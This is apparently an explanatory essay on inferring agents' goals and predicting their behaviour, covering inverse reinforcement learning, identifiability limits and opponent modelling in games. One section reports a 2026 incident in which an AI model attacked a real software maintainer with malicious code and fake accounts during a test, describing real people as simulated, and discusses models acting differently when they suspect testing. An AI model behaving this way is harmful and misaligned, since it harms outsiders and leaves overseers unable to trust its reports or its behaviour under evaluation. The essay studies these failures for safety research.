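In one experiment, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid walked right for a few squares and then stopped. The controls were then reversed in a new environment, so that the "right" action moved the agent left. The predicted policy still tended to repeat the original actions, and closely resembled a policy built purely for mimicry. Inferring the goal with no restriction on what it might be produced something close to imitation.

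The number of demonstrations was not lower either. To recover the centroid exactly, the observer has to see the agent at least once in every situation it visits. Observing ln(m/δ)/p trajectories is enough with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of those situations and p is the probability that a trajectory includes the rarest one. If there are 20 situations and the rarest occurs in one trajectory out of ten, about 60 trajectories are enough at 95% confidence. An imitator would need the same number to see every situation.

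Considering only a few possible goals reduces the number of observations needed, but it can also mislead the observer. Suppose the mouse in the room is a toy that always rolls straight ahead. After three steps, an observer who considers only the cheese, the nest and the water will be 96% sure that it wants the cheese, and will wrongly expect it to stop there. The observer is this confident largely because the correct explanation was not among the candidates. If the observer had included "always rolls straight ahead" as a fourth candidate and started with all four equally likely, the same three steps would have given that rule a probability of 74% and the cheese only 25%.

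### Choosing informative demonstrations

Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. The observers discussed so far had no control over which ones they saw, but an observer who can choose the situations, or who learns from someone who chooses them to be helpful, may need very few demonstrations.

Suppose a mouse on its way to the exit can make a detour to fetch cheese. The mouse always does what is best for it, and an observer wants to know the longest detour it considers worthwhile. If it makes a 6-step detour, the cheese is worth at least 6 steps to it. If it refuses a 12-step detour, the cheese is worth at most 12. The observer would then learn nothing new from seeing it accept a 3-step detour, because the first observation already implied that it would.

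Now let the mouse accept detours of up to 8 steps and refuse longer ones, and let the mazes have detours of 1 to 20 steps. The number of mazes the observer must see depends on who picks them:

- A teacher who knows the mouse needs to show only two mazes, with detours of 8 and 9 steps. Together they settle all the others.
- An observer who picks the mazes without knowing the answer can halve the remaining range each time, and needs at most five.
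- An observer who sees mazes at random has to wait until both of the decisive ones have come up, which takes 30 mazes on average.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to rewards with many features. Each action the agent takes shows that, under its reward function, that action is at least as good as every alternative. If w stands for the weights and μ(s,a) for the expected totals of the features after taking action a in situation s, this means

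w · (μ(s, action taken) − μ(s, alternative)) ≥ 0

Each inequality rules out some of the possible weights. Once the agent has acted in every situation, the remaining weights are exactly those under which its policy is optimal. Many of the inequalities are redundant, like the one for the 3-step detour, so a few demonstrations can often define the same set.

Finding the smallest selection of demonstrations is a *set cover* problem, which means choosing as few overlapping groups as possible that together include everything. Each demonstration is a group, and its members are the inequalities it establishes. A greedy method picks the demonstration that establishes the most new inequalities, then repeats until none are missing. The 2018 preprint of *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this procedure always finishes and gives it an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e,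 or about 63%. For greedy selection, this figure normally means that the picks cover at least 63% of what the best possible selection could cover with the same number of picks. Continuous environments have too many situations to list, so there the method uses a sample of the agent's trajectories.

An observer who chooses its own questions needs at least as many examples as the smallest selection, because it cannot choose better than a teacher who already knows the answer. Brown and Niekum use this to calculate the minimum number of queries an active learner would need. They also built a learning program that makes better use of informative demonstrations than a standard one does. An observer can learn more from an example if it knows that someone chose the example to be informative. For instance, a detour of 8 steps suggests that 8 is near the limit if a helpful teacher chose the example,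 but not if the maze was random.

A teacher can also adapt to the learner while teaching. Kamalaruban et al. (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a car-driving simulator and found that a program learned much faster from an adaptive teacher than from an uninformative one. They designed one method for teachers who know exactly how the learner updates its beliefs and another for teachers who know very little about it.

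Inferring the goal saves fewer observations when the agent is inconsistent. A noisy-rational mouse makes the most mistakes in the two decisive mazes, because it has the least to gain there from choosing correctly. Suppose the cheese is worth 8.5 steps to the mouse and β is 1, with Q measured in steps. The mouse then accepts a detour of 8 steps only 62% of the time. An observer would have to watch it face that detour about 24 times, instead of once, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the cheese is worth 8.5 steps rather than 7.5.

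## When will more observation not help?

Watching an agent for longer can make up for its inconsistency, but it won't help an observer choose between two descriptions of the agent that imply the same behaviour in every situation the observer can see. A question is *identifiable* from a given kind of observation if an unlimited number of such observations would settle it. Otherwise, the observer needs a different kind of evidence or an extra assumption.

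### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. As Metelli and colleagues note, researchers have known since then that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. All policies are equally good under it, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

Suppose a mouse lives beside a stream, and the only cheese is at the far end of a bridge. An observer watches a thousand runs, each of which ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. The mouse may be rewarded for reaching cheese or for crossing the bridge. The two reward functions agree on the total for every possible route, so even the mouse's mistakes can't show the observer which one it has. If someone then moves the cheese to the near bank, the observer can't tell from those runs whether the mouse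 will go to the cheese or cross the bridge.

| What earns points | Cheese across the bridge | Cheese on the near bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese | Crosses | Stays on the near bank |
| Crossing the bridge | Crosses | Crosses |
| Nothing | Could do anything | Could do anything |

The zero reward is the easiest of these to dismiss. Under the noisy-rational model, a mouse with no preferences picks its actions at random, so it would be very unlikely to cross on every run. The other two explain the mouse's behavior equally well, no matter how many runs we observe.

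Metelli and colleagues use a formula that describes every reward function under which the agent's policy is optimal. Leaving out the time step, it is

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s,a)

Here V assigns any number to each situation, and E[V(s′)] is its average value in the situation that follows the action. A is zero for the actions the agent takes, and zero or more for all others. Over a whole run, the V terms cancel on average, so they do not affect which route is best. But they cancel only if actions lead where they did in the observed environment. If the same action leads somewhere else, two reward functions that had the same best route may now have different ones.

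*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the usual models of rationality, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was learned, but that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment. Programs that have to return a single reward function often break the tie with a rule, such as choosing the one under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this choice is not evidence that the agent has that goal.

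### Behaviour does not separate goals from errors

A mouse that always walks away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and misread the signs on the walls. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone cannot decide between such explanations. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Any reward function can explain any policy, because some planner always turns that reward function into that policy.

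The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and argue that this does not help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than the policy. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply follows π. In another, it gets a point for each action that π prescribes, and takes the action with the most points.
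3. Every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pursue the worst outcome instead of the best. A chess player who wants to win and plays well becomes one who wants to lose and plays terribly.
4. A sensible explanation of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

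Preferring simpler explanations therefore tends to favour the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third points for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture the fourth, citing evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. Watching the agent perform many different tasks may not help either, because a planner can include mistakes for each task.

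The argument is a much smaller problem for prediction than for the study of motives. It assumes an observer who already knows the agent's whole policy, and so can predict the agent perfectly whichever explanation is right. The choice of explanation matters for prediction only when the observer has seen part of the policy and has to guess the rest. For example, if someone takes down the signs in the maze, a mouse that was misreading them may find the cheese, while one that dislikes cheese will still avoid it.

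### Do modest assumptions about rationality solve the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone.

The noisy-rational model is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the possibility that a chess player is skillfully trying to lose. But it treats mistakes as random, and people often repeat the same mistake.

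Suppose a mouse can reach its cheese by two routes, and always takes the one that is two steps longer because it has never noticed the other. With β = 1, a noisy-rational mouse that knew both routes would take the longer one only 12% of the time. If it also enjoyed something along that route as much as saving four steps, it would go that way 88% of the time. Each trip multiplies the odds in favour of this second explanation by 7.4, so an observer who started at a million to one against it would favour it by nearly 500 to 1 after ten trips. More observation makes this observer surer of a false explanation. The observer will still predict the mouse correctly in this maze, but not in one where the mouse can see both routes.

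Skalse and Abate study how wrong such assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes badly wrong. They find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error but highly sensitive to others. The inferred reward can be very wrong after even a mild error about where actions lead or about the agent's *discount factor*, γ, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait.

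Suppose a mouse will wait up to 20 steps for blue cheese instead of eating plain cheese at once. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, a 20-step wait reduces the value of the blue cheese to 36% (0.95^20), so the mouse must value it about 2.8 times as much as the plain. If γ is 0.90, the wait reduces it to 12%, and the mouse must value it about 8.2 times as much. Two observers who assume these different values of γ will make the same predictions about when the mouse will wait for one piece of blue instead of eating one piece of plain. But they will disagree about whether it would take one piece of blue or five pieces of plain when both are within reach.

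A mistaken belief about the environment can have a similar effect. In an example adapted from Metelli and colleagues, an agent always pulls a lever that opens a bright room 51% of the time and a dark room otherwise, and ignores a second lever that opens each room half the time. An observer who thinks the first lever opens the bright room 49% of the time will conclude that the agent prefers the dark room. This observer will still predict the right lever, because the two errors cancel out, but will predict the wrong room once the agent can walk into either one directly.

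The results on wrong assumptions therefore only partly support the reply. Modest assumptions can give useful forecasts in situations like those observed, even if the inferred goal is wrong, but the forecasts become unreliable when the agent faces a new kind of choice. More realistic assumptions reduce this risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the agent's behaviour became more accurate.

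### Knowing what an agent wants but not what it believes

An agent's choices also depend on what it thinks its actions will cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can prevent prediction even when the observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data. They represent the agent's *world model*, its internal account of what causes what, as a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on unobserved factors. They claim only that an AI system behaves as if it contained such equations, not that it literally does.

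Their main results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent is competent. In the observed environment, it has correct beliefs about how likely every outcome is after each possible decision. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*.
- The agent is optimal. It takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The observer can measure that utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows how often each outcome follows each decision. The agent must therefore have tried every decision at least occasionally.

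Then someone changes the environment by fixing a variable Z at some value z. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference in the utility the agent expects from them after the change. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the agent knows some fact c at the time it decides. Of all cases in the original environment after decision d, let p be the share in which c held and Z was already z, u the average utility in those cases, and m the share in which Z was not z. For another decision, d′, call the same quantities p′, u′ and m′. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies

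up / (p + m) > (u′p′ + m′) / (p′ + m′)

The data show what happened when Z was already z, but not what would have happened in the other cases if someone had forced Z to that value. For those cases, the left side gives d the worst possible utility, 0, and the right side gives d′ the best, 1. If the left side is still larger, d has higher expected utility than d′ in every world model that fits the data, and the observer can rule out d′. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

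#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have it at a certain level, here called the target level. The system knows exactly how often each result follows each treatment:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
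| At target level, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| At target level, does not recover | 20% | 0% |
| Not at target level, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Not at target level, does not recover | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 has the higher recovery rate, both overall (60% against 40%) and among patients at the target blood pressure (100% against 50%). Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which keeps every patient's blood pressure at the target. It may seem obvious that the system will choose treatment 1.

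But the 60% of patients who were not at the target level before might respond differently once the drug puts them there, and the observer can't tell from the data how the system expects them to respond. If it expects none of them to recover on treatment 1 and all to recover on treatment 0, the expected recovery rates are 40% and 80%, so the preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at its minimum, −0.4. If it expects the reverse, the rates are 100% and 20%, and the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at its minimum, −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

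More records from the same hospital would not help, because the observer already knows these percentages exactly, but records from a different mix of patients would. If 90% had been at the target level anyway, with the same recovery rates as before at that level, treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. At these recovery rates, the observer can do so whenever more than two-thirds of patients are already at the target level.

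#### Relaxing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also calculate minimum gaps for an observer who knows less. The closer a minimum gap is to −1, the less the data narrow down the system's choice.

| What the observer assumes | Minimum gap, 1 over 0 | Minimum gap, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
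| The system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

An agent that is not perfectly optimal may notice only differences in utility larger than some amount λ. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the minimum utility gap in favour of another decision is greater than λ. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's goal relates to the measured utility, the observer can't make any prediction about the new environment.

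### What does help

Watching the agent in several environments can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior in one of them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an observer can identify an optimal agent's reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward, by watching it in environments that cover every possible way actions could lead to outcomes. This result assumes that the agent is optimal, so it does not help an observer tell an agent's goals from its errors.

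Theorem 2 of Bellot and colleagues extends their condition to agents that are competent in several environments. Suppose a change will set every patient's blood pressure and weight to target values, and 40% of patients already meet each target, independently of the other. Only 16% meet both, so the observer has no direct evidence about the other 84%. In a trial that had already set everyone's blood pressure to the target, the 40% at the target weight would meet both, and the observer would lack direct evidence about only 60%. The theorem compares the best lower limit from any environment for one decision with the best upper limit from any environment for the other.

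An observer who can choose the environments may need only a few of them. Suppose the mouse always heads for the same one of eight landmarks, but in every recorded maze all eight stand together in one corner. A thousand trajectories through these mazes could not rule out any of the eight. If the observer builds each new maze with half of the remaining candidates on the left and half on the right, three mazes are enough to identify the landmark, provided that the mouse makes no mistakes.

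Evidence about an agent's internals can help when new environments are not available. Bellot and colleagues trace the uncertainty to the observer's ignorance of the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions, and show that even partial knowledge of a world model's structure can narrow the possibilities. For example, suppose engineers found that the medical system does not distinguish between a patient whose pressure is at the target level because of a drug and one whose pressure is naturally at that level. The system would then estimate recovery rates of 100% and 50%, and the observer could confidently predict that it would choose treatment 1.

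### Agents that react to being tested

Opponents in a game may change their play when they realise that someone is modelling them, and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test. If so, more tests of the same kind won't show how they behave at other times. In the terms of Theorem 1, "this is not a test" is a value that never occurs in the data. As the share of cases with that value approaches zero, the minimum gap approaches −1 and the observer can't rule anything out. If the agent can't tell tests from other situations, its behaviour in tests is a fair sample.

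In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described the people it targeted as simulated.

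In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, which they edited in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the attack. When asked, it answered more than half the time, after about four edits on average, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

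An observer who relied on the model's answers would have predicted the opposite of what it did. Answering a question and carrying out a long task are different situations, so evidence from one may not transfer to the other. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

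Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Although Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved the same way, their written reasoning supports different predictions. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected an attack as harmful or outside the exercise, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so was easier.

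It is also unclear how far Opus 5.5's record applies outside tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's more recent models considered this much more often, and attacked rarely or never. The researchers could not determine whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

A model can also look worse than it would be in ordinary use if it suspects a test and believes that nothing it does is real. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 had said that real people were simulated.

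Much of this analysis depends on the models' written reasoning, which can show why a model held back when its actions alone cannot. But the models under investigation wrote this reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge they do not know how to verify it.

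## How do programs learn to predict the other player in a game?

In a game, the observer is usually one of the players, so acting on its forecasts affects what it sees of the other player and what that player does next. Programs mainly use four methods to build an opponent model: counting past moves, weighing a list of candidate types, learning a small machine that reproduces the moves, and working out what the other player expects.

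### Counting past moves

In fictitious play, if the other player has made a certain move k times in the previous t − 1 rounds, the predicted probability of that move is k/(t − 1). The method needs no theory of the opponent, but it ignores the order of the moves, so if a player strictly alternates between left and right, the forecast for each stays near 50%.

The usual remedy is to keep separate counts for different situations. If each player has two possible moves, a round has four possible outcomes, so an observer that takes only the last round into account needs four sets of counts. An observer that takes the last three rounds into account needs 64. Twenty observations of a situation are enough for a forecast close to the best possible, but collecting 20 for each of 64 situations takes at least 1,280 rounds.

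### Weighing a list of types

An observer who has a short list of candidate types can learn much faster. Suppose a hider and a seeker each choose left or right. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The seeker thinks the hider is equally likely to be one of two types:

- a biased random player, who chooses left 70% of the time
- a "win-stay, lose-shift" player, who repeats a winning move and switches after a losing one, but breaks this rule 10% of the time.

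After each round, the seeker multiplies the odds between the two types by the ratio of the hider's move's probability under one type to its probability under the other. The seeker skips the first move because the second type's rule depends on the previous round.

| Round | Previous round | Rule calls for | Hider plays | Ratio | Probability of win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Won with left | Left | Left | 0.9/0.7 | 0.56 |
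| 3 | Lost with left | Right | Right | 0.9/0.3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Won with right | Right | Right | 0.9/0.3 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Lost with right | Left | Left | 0.9/0.7 | 0.94 |

If the hider loses round 5, the seeker predicts an 86% chance that the hider will choose right in round 6. A seeker that only counted past choices would predict left, because the hider chose left in three of the first five rounds.

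Rounds 3 and 4 provided most of the evidence because the random player seldom goes right. The seeker can make such rounds more common by catching the hider on the left. A hider following the rule then moves right, so the predictions for the two types differ. The method's weakness is that the true type may be missing from the list, as with the toy mouse that always rolls straight ahead.

### Learning a finite automaton

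A *finite automaton* is a machine with a few internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Without its 10% of errors, the win-stay, lose-shift player is an automaton with two states, "left" and "right". The observer tries to find an automaton that would have produced all the recorded moves.

For a game with two moves each, there are (2s²)^s ways to fill in a machine with s states. That is 64 for two states, about 310 million for five and about 10^23 for ten. The data needed to identify the right machine grows much more slowly. If every observed move ruled out half of the remaining machines, 77 moves would be enough to identify the right one among the 10^23.

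The search is harder. Albrecht and Stone note that learning an automaton from behaviour, even approximately, is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time as the number of states grows.

Discovering some states is also risky. Suppose a partner cooperates until someone cheats it once, and then never cooperates again. As long as nobody cheats, it behaves exactly like one that always cooperates. The observer can find out which it is only by cheating, and may lose the partner's cooperation for good.

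### Modelling what the other player expects

The other player may also be making predictions. Suppose the hider has gone left in seven of the last ten rounds. A seeker who goes by this count will look left. A hider who expects this will go right, and a seeker who expects the switch will look right. The same record supports opposite predictions, depending on how many steps ahead the hider reasons. A recursive model infers the number of steps from the rounds in which different numbers would lead to different moves.

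Number-guessing games show the steps more clearly. Each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 40. If everyone reasons that far, the best guess is 32, and after another step it is about 26. Continuing indefinitely leads to the bottom of the range, where the players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

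People's play is often far from equilibrium. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) fitted a model in which people either play an equilibrium or choose at random. The best fit attributed well over half of the prediction to random choice, which is strong evidence against using equilibrium to forecast people's first moves.

Each extra level of recursion makes the model more complicated. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a family of recursive players for hide-and-seek. The simplest player estimates how often its opponent makes each move, and two numbers describe its internal state. A player that models this simple player needs 13 numbers, and one that models both of them needs 37. An observer has to infer these numbers from a sequence of left and right moves.

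### Poker: learning from 200 hands

Poker adds hidden cards and luck. A human opponent may play only two or three hundred hands, so a program has to learn quickly. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) tested Bayesian updating in 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with a six-card deck, and two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10^18 possible states.

Before each match, their program drew 1,000 complete strategies at random from its prior. After every hand, it multiplied each strategy's weight by the probability that the strategy would produce the opponent's actions. It then played a best response to the most probable strategy, to one drawn at random according to the weights, or to the whole weighted mixture. In Leduc hold'em, the prior treated every decision separately, as if the program had already seen the opponent fold twice, call twice and raise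 twice.

Against Leduc opponents drawn from this prior, the program won more than Vexbot, an established program that relied on observed frequencies. For two of the three kinds of response, the winning rate levelled off within ten hands. Southey and colleagues point out that these opponents were the most favourable case for the method.

When the opponent played a Nash equilibrium instead, one of the 1,000 strategies still came to dominate the rest in fewer than 20 hands. The prior suited this opponent poorly, so the program was probably settling on the best of a poor set of matches. Southey and colleagues expect that with a larger sample of strategies, it would have taken longer for one to dominate.

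In Texas hold'em, a program almost never faces exactly the same decision twice, so it must use what it observes in one situation to predict the opponent's play in others. An expert therefore designed a prior that describes a whole strategy with ten numbers, such as how strong a hand the player needs to raise and how often the player bluffs. Even so, the Bayesian program using this prior did only about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. Two hundred hands may have been too few to identify a good model.

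### Why folded hands hide evidence

If either player folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the observer sees a raise but not whether it was a bluff. The observer can still learn from the hand with Bayes' rule, by adding up the probability of the observed actions over every set of cards the opponent might have held.

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack and always raises with a king. One possible strategy bluffs with 10% of its jacks, and another with 50%. If the observer folds to a raise, it learns only that the opponent raised. The first strategy raises 55% of the time and the second 75%, so a raise is only 1.36 times as likely under the second. If the observer calls and sees a jack, that result is five times as likely under the second strategy, which is about as much evidence as five raises to which the observer folded.

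Folding can also keep a program from correcting a mistake. Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot could come to predict that its opponent would always show a winning hand in certain situations. It then folded in those situations, so it never saw the hands that would have proved the prediction wrong.

### The risk of trusting a thin model

In two-player poker, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, apart from any advantage of position, but it gives up chances to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. A program that relies on a model of its opponent can win more, but it can also lose heavily if the model is wrong. Johanson and Bowling measured this trade-off in Texas hold'em in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), using models built from 100 to one million observed games. The observer could see all the cards, which made its task easier than in real play.

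The opponent was slightly too aggressive. In the simplified version of the game, the best strategy against it would win 28 thousandths of a bet per game more than equilibrium play would. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per game. Luck makes such small gains hard to measure, and detecting a difference of 10 thousandths with 95% confidence can take over a million games.

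The model recorded how often the opponent folded, called or raised at each decision point, and assumed a call wherever it had no data. An older method, the *restricted Nash response*, assumes the opponent follows the model with a fixed probability p and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the program both easier to exploit and less successful against the actual opponent. The program could do worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the data. Even with a million games, setting p too high reduced its winnings.

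Johanson and Bowling's *data-biased response* instead sets the trust separately for each decision point. In one version, the trust after n observations of that point is

P_max × n/(n + 1)

The designer chooses P_max, the upper limit on the model's weight. If it is 1, the program gives the model no weight where it has no observations, half weight after one and 90% after nine. Where the model has no weight, the program prepares for the worst possible opponent. This method remained useful with any amount of data, although 100 or 1,000 games added very little. Its plotted gains stayed below 20 thousandths, out of a possible 28.

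The formula also has a Bayesian justification. When P_max is 1, it gives the best guaranteed result for an observer who can't choose between priors but is sure that none of them carries more weight than a single observation at any decision point.

The source of the games also mattered. A million games of the opponent playing against itself were useless to the older method, because the opponent's own style never produces some situations. Games against a program that calls or raises at random and never folds put the opponent in many more situations. The data-biased method could use either source, but did better with the games against the random program.

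Southey and colleagues' result with ten hands is consistent with Johanson and Bowling's with 100,000 games, because the first program played a tiny game against opponents drawn from a prior it knew, while the second had to learn a much larger game one decision at a time. More data does not guarantee success. Ganzfried (2025) shows that existing opponent-modelling methods for games with hidden information may not converge on the opponent's true strategy, even when the opponent never changes and comes from a known prior.

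### When the target is learning too

All these poker models assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. If both players learn, each changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* gives an example with two players who both use fictitious play and do better when their moves differ. If each expects the other to play A, both play B. Then each expects B, and both play A. They can alternate like this forever. The frequency of each move approaches 50%, which is an equilibrium, but a bystander who noticed the alternation could predict every move.

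Bayesian players can do better if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, which is a positive probability on the strategy the other is actually using. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that if such players meet in an infinitely repeated game, know their own payoffs and always choose a best response to their beliefs, their forecasts eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

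This is possible because a strategy here is a complete rule for responding to any history, including how the player learns. The rule stays fixed even though the moves it produces change. The grain of truth limits errors because, if a player's prior gives the true strategy probability w, its mixture of candidates gives any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. The expected log-likelihood ratios in favour of the truth, summed over the whole game, therefore can't exceed ln(1/w).

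If w is one in a million, the limit is 13.8. In a two-move game, each round in which the forecast is wrong by at least ten percentage points counts for at least 0.02 toward that limit, so there can be at most about 690 such rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

The guarantee covers only the situations that arise, so the players may remain wrong about what the other would have done in other situations. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) explains that behaviour can settle even if beliefs never stop changing, because a player's choices depend on its forecasts of how the game will actually continue.

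#### Is the condition realistic?

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) argues that a grain of truth is hard to obtain. In many repeated games, if players have suitably diverse beliefs and respond to them optimally, each will choose a strategy the other had ruled out.

The hide-and-seek example suggests why. The seeker's list contained a biased random player and a win-stay, lose-shift player. The seeker's best strategy is to work out which one it faces and respond accordingly, but that strategy is not on the list. If the hider responds to a similar list of simple types, its strategy will also be missing from the seeker's list. Adding more complicated types can make the best responses more complicated too, so that they are still missing. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extends the impossibility result to a large class of games.

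Nachbar's theorem does not rule out every set of beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) both describe a class of policies large enough to include good responses to beliefs about the class itself. The theorem does not apply to this class because one of its technical conditions is not met. But "limit-computable" means that a program can only approach the right answer through successive revisions, and there may be no way to determine when it has reached it.

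Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, raise a different problem, when players don't know each other's exact payoffs. In hide-and-seek, the equilibrium is for both players to choose left or right at random. But a rational player has a reason to randomise only if both moves seem exactly equally good. If each player's payoffs differ from the standard ones by tiny random amounts, an exact tie has probability zero, so each player makes a definite choice. A player who could predict the other's choice would exploit it, and the other would then have a reason to change.

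Foster and Young conclude that perfectly rational players in such games cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In a positive fraction of rounds, their forecast probabilities remain far from the true ones.

This result applies to perfectly rational players whose interests conflict. An opponent who follows a simple learning rule can still be predictable to someone who knows the rule, as the two counting players were to the bystander. A player can also do well without good forecasts. If a fictitious player adds a suitable amount of random noise to its choices, its average payoff per round approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, even against an opponent who keeps changing. The expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

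### Language models as players

Because good play does not require good forecasts, a language model that wins may not have worked out what its opponent is thinking. Xie and colleagues designed their hide-and-seek experiments to separate three abilities:

- *Payoff.* The model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against a known program, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each defeat.
- *Forecast.* The model reads a recorded match and estimates the probability of the opponent's next move. Since the record is fixed, its answers can't change what it sees next.
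- *Belief.* The model estimates what the opponent expects *it* to do.

The opponents include a biased random player, a win-stay, lose-shift player and the recursive players. The researchers run these programs, so they know the exact probability of each move and what each recursive player expects. They can compare forecasts with the true probabilities instead of the moves actually played, so a perfect forecast has an error of zero.

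A model can play a two-move game well with poor probability forecasts, because forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves. Before this training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker against the most advanced recursive player in the training set. One trained version gained an average of 2.3 points as seeker, and its average loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A second version, trained to write out a prediction before moving, also played better in both roles. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts had a higher mean squared error than always answering 50% (0.131 compared with 0.052).

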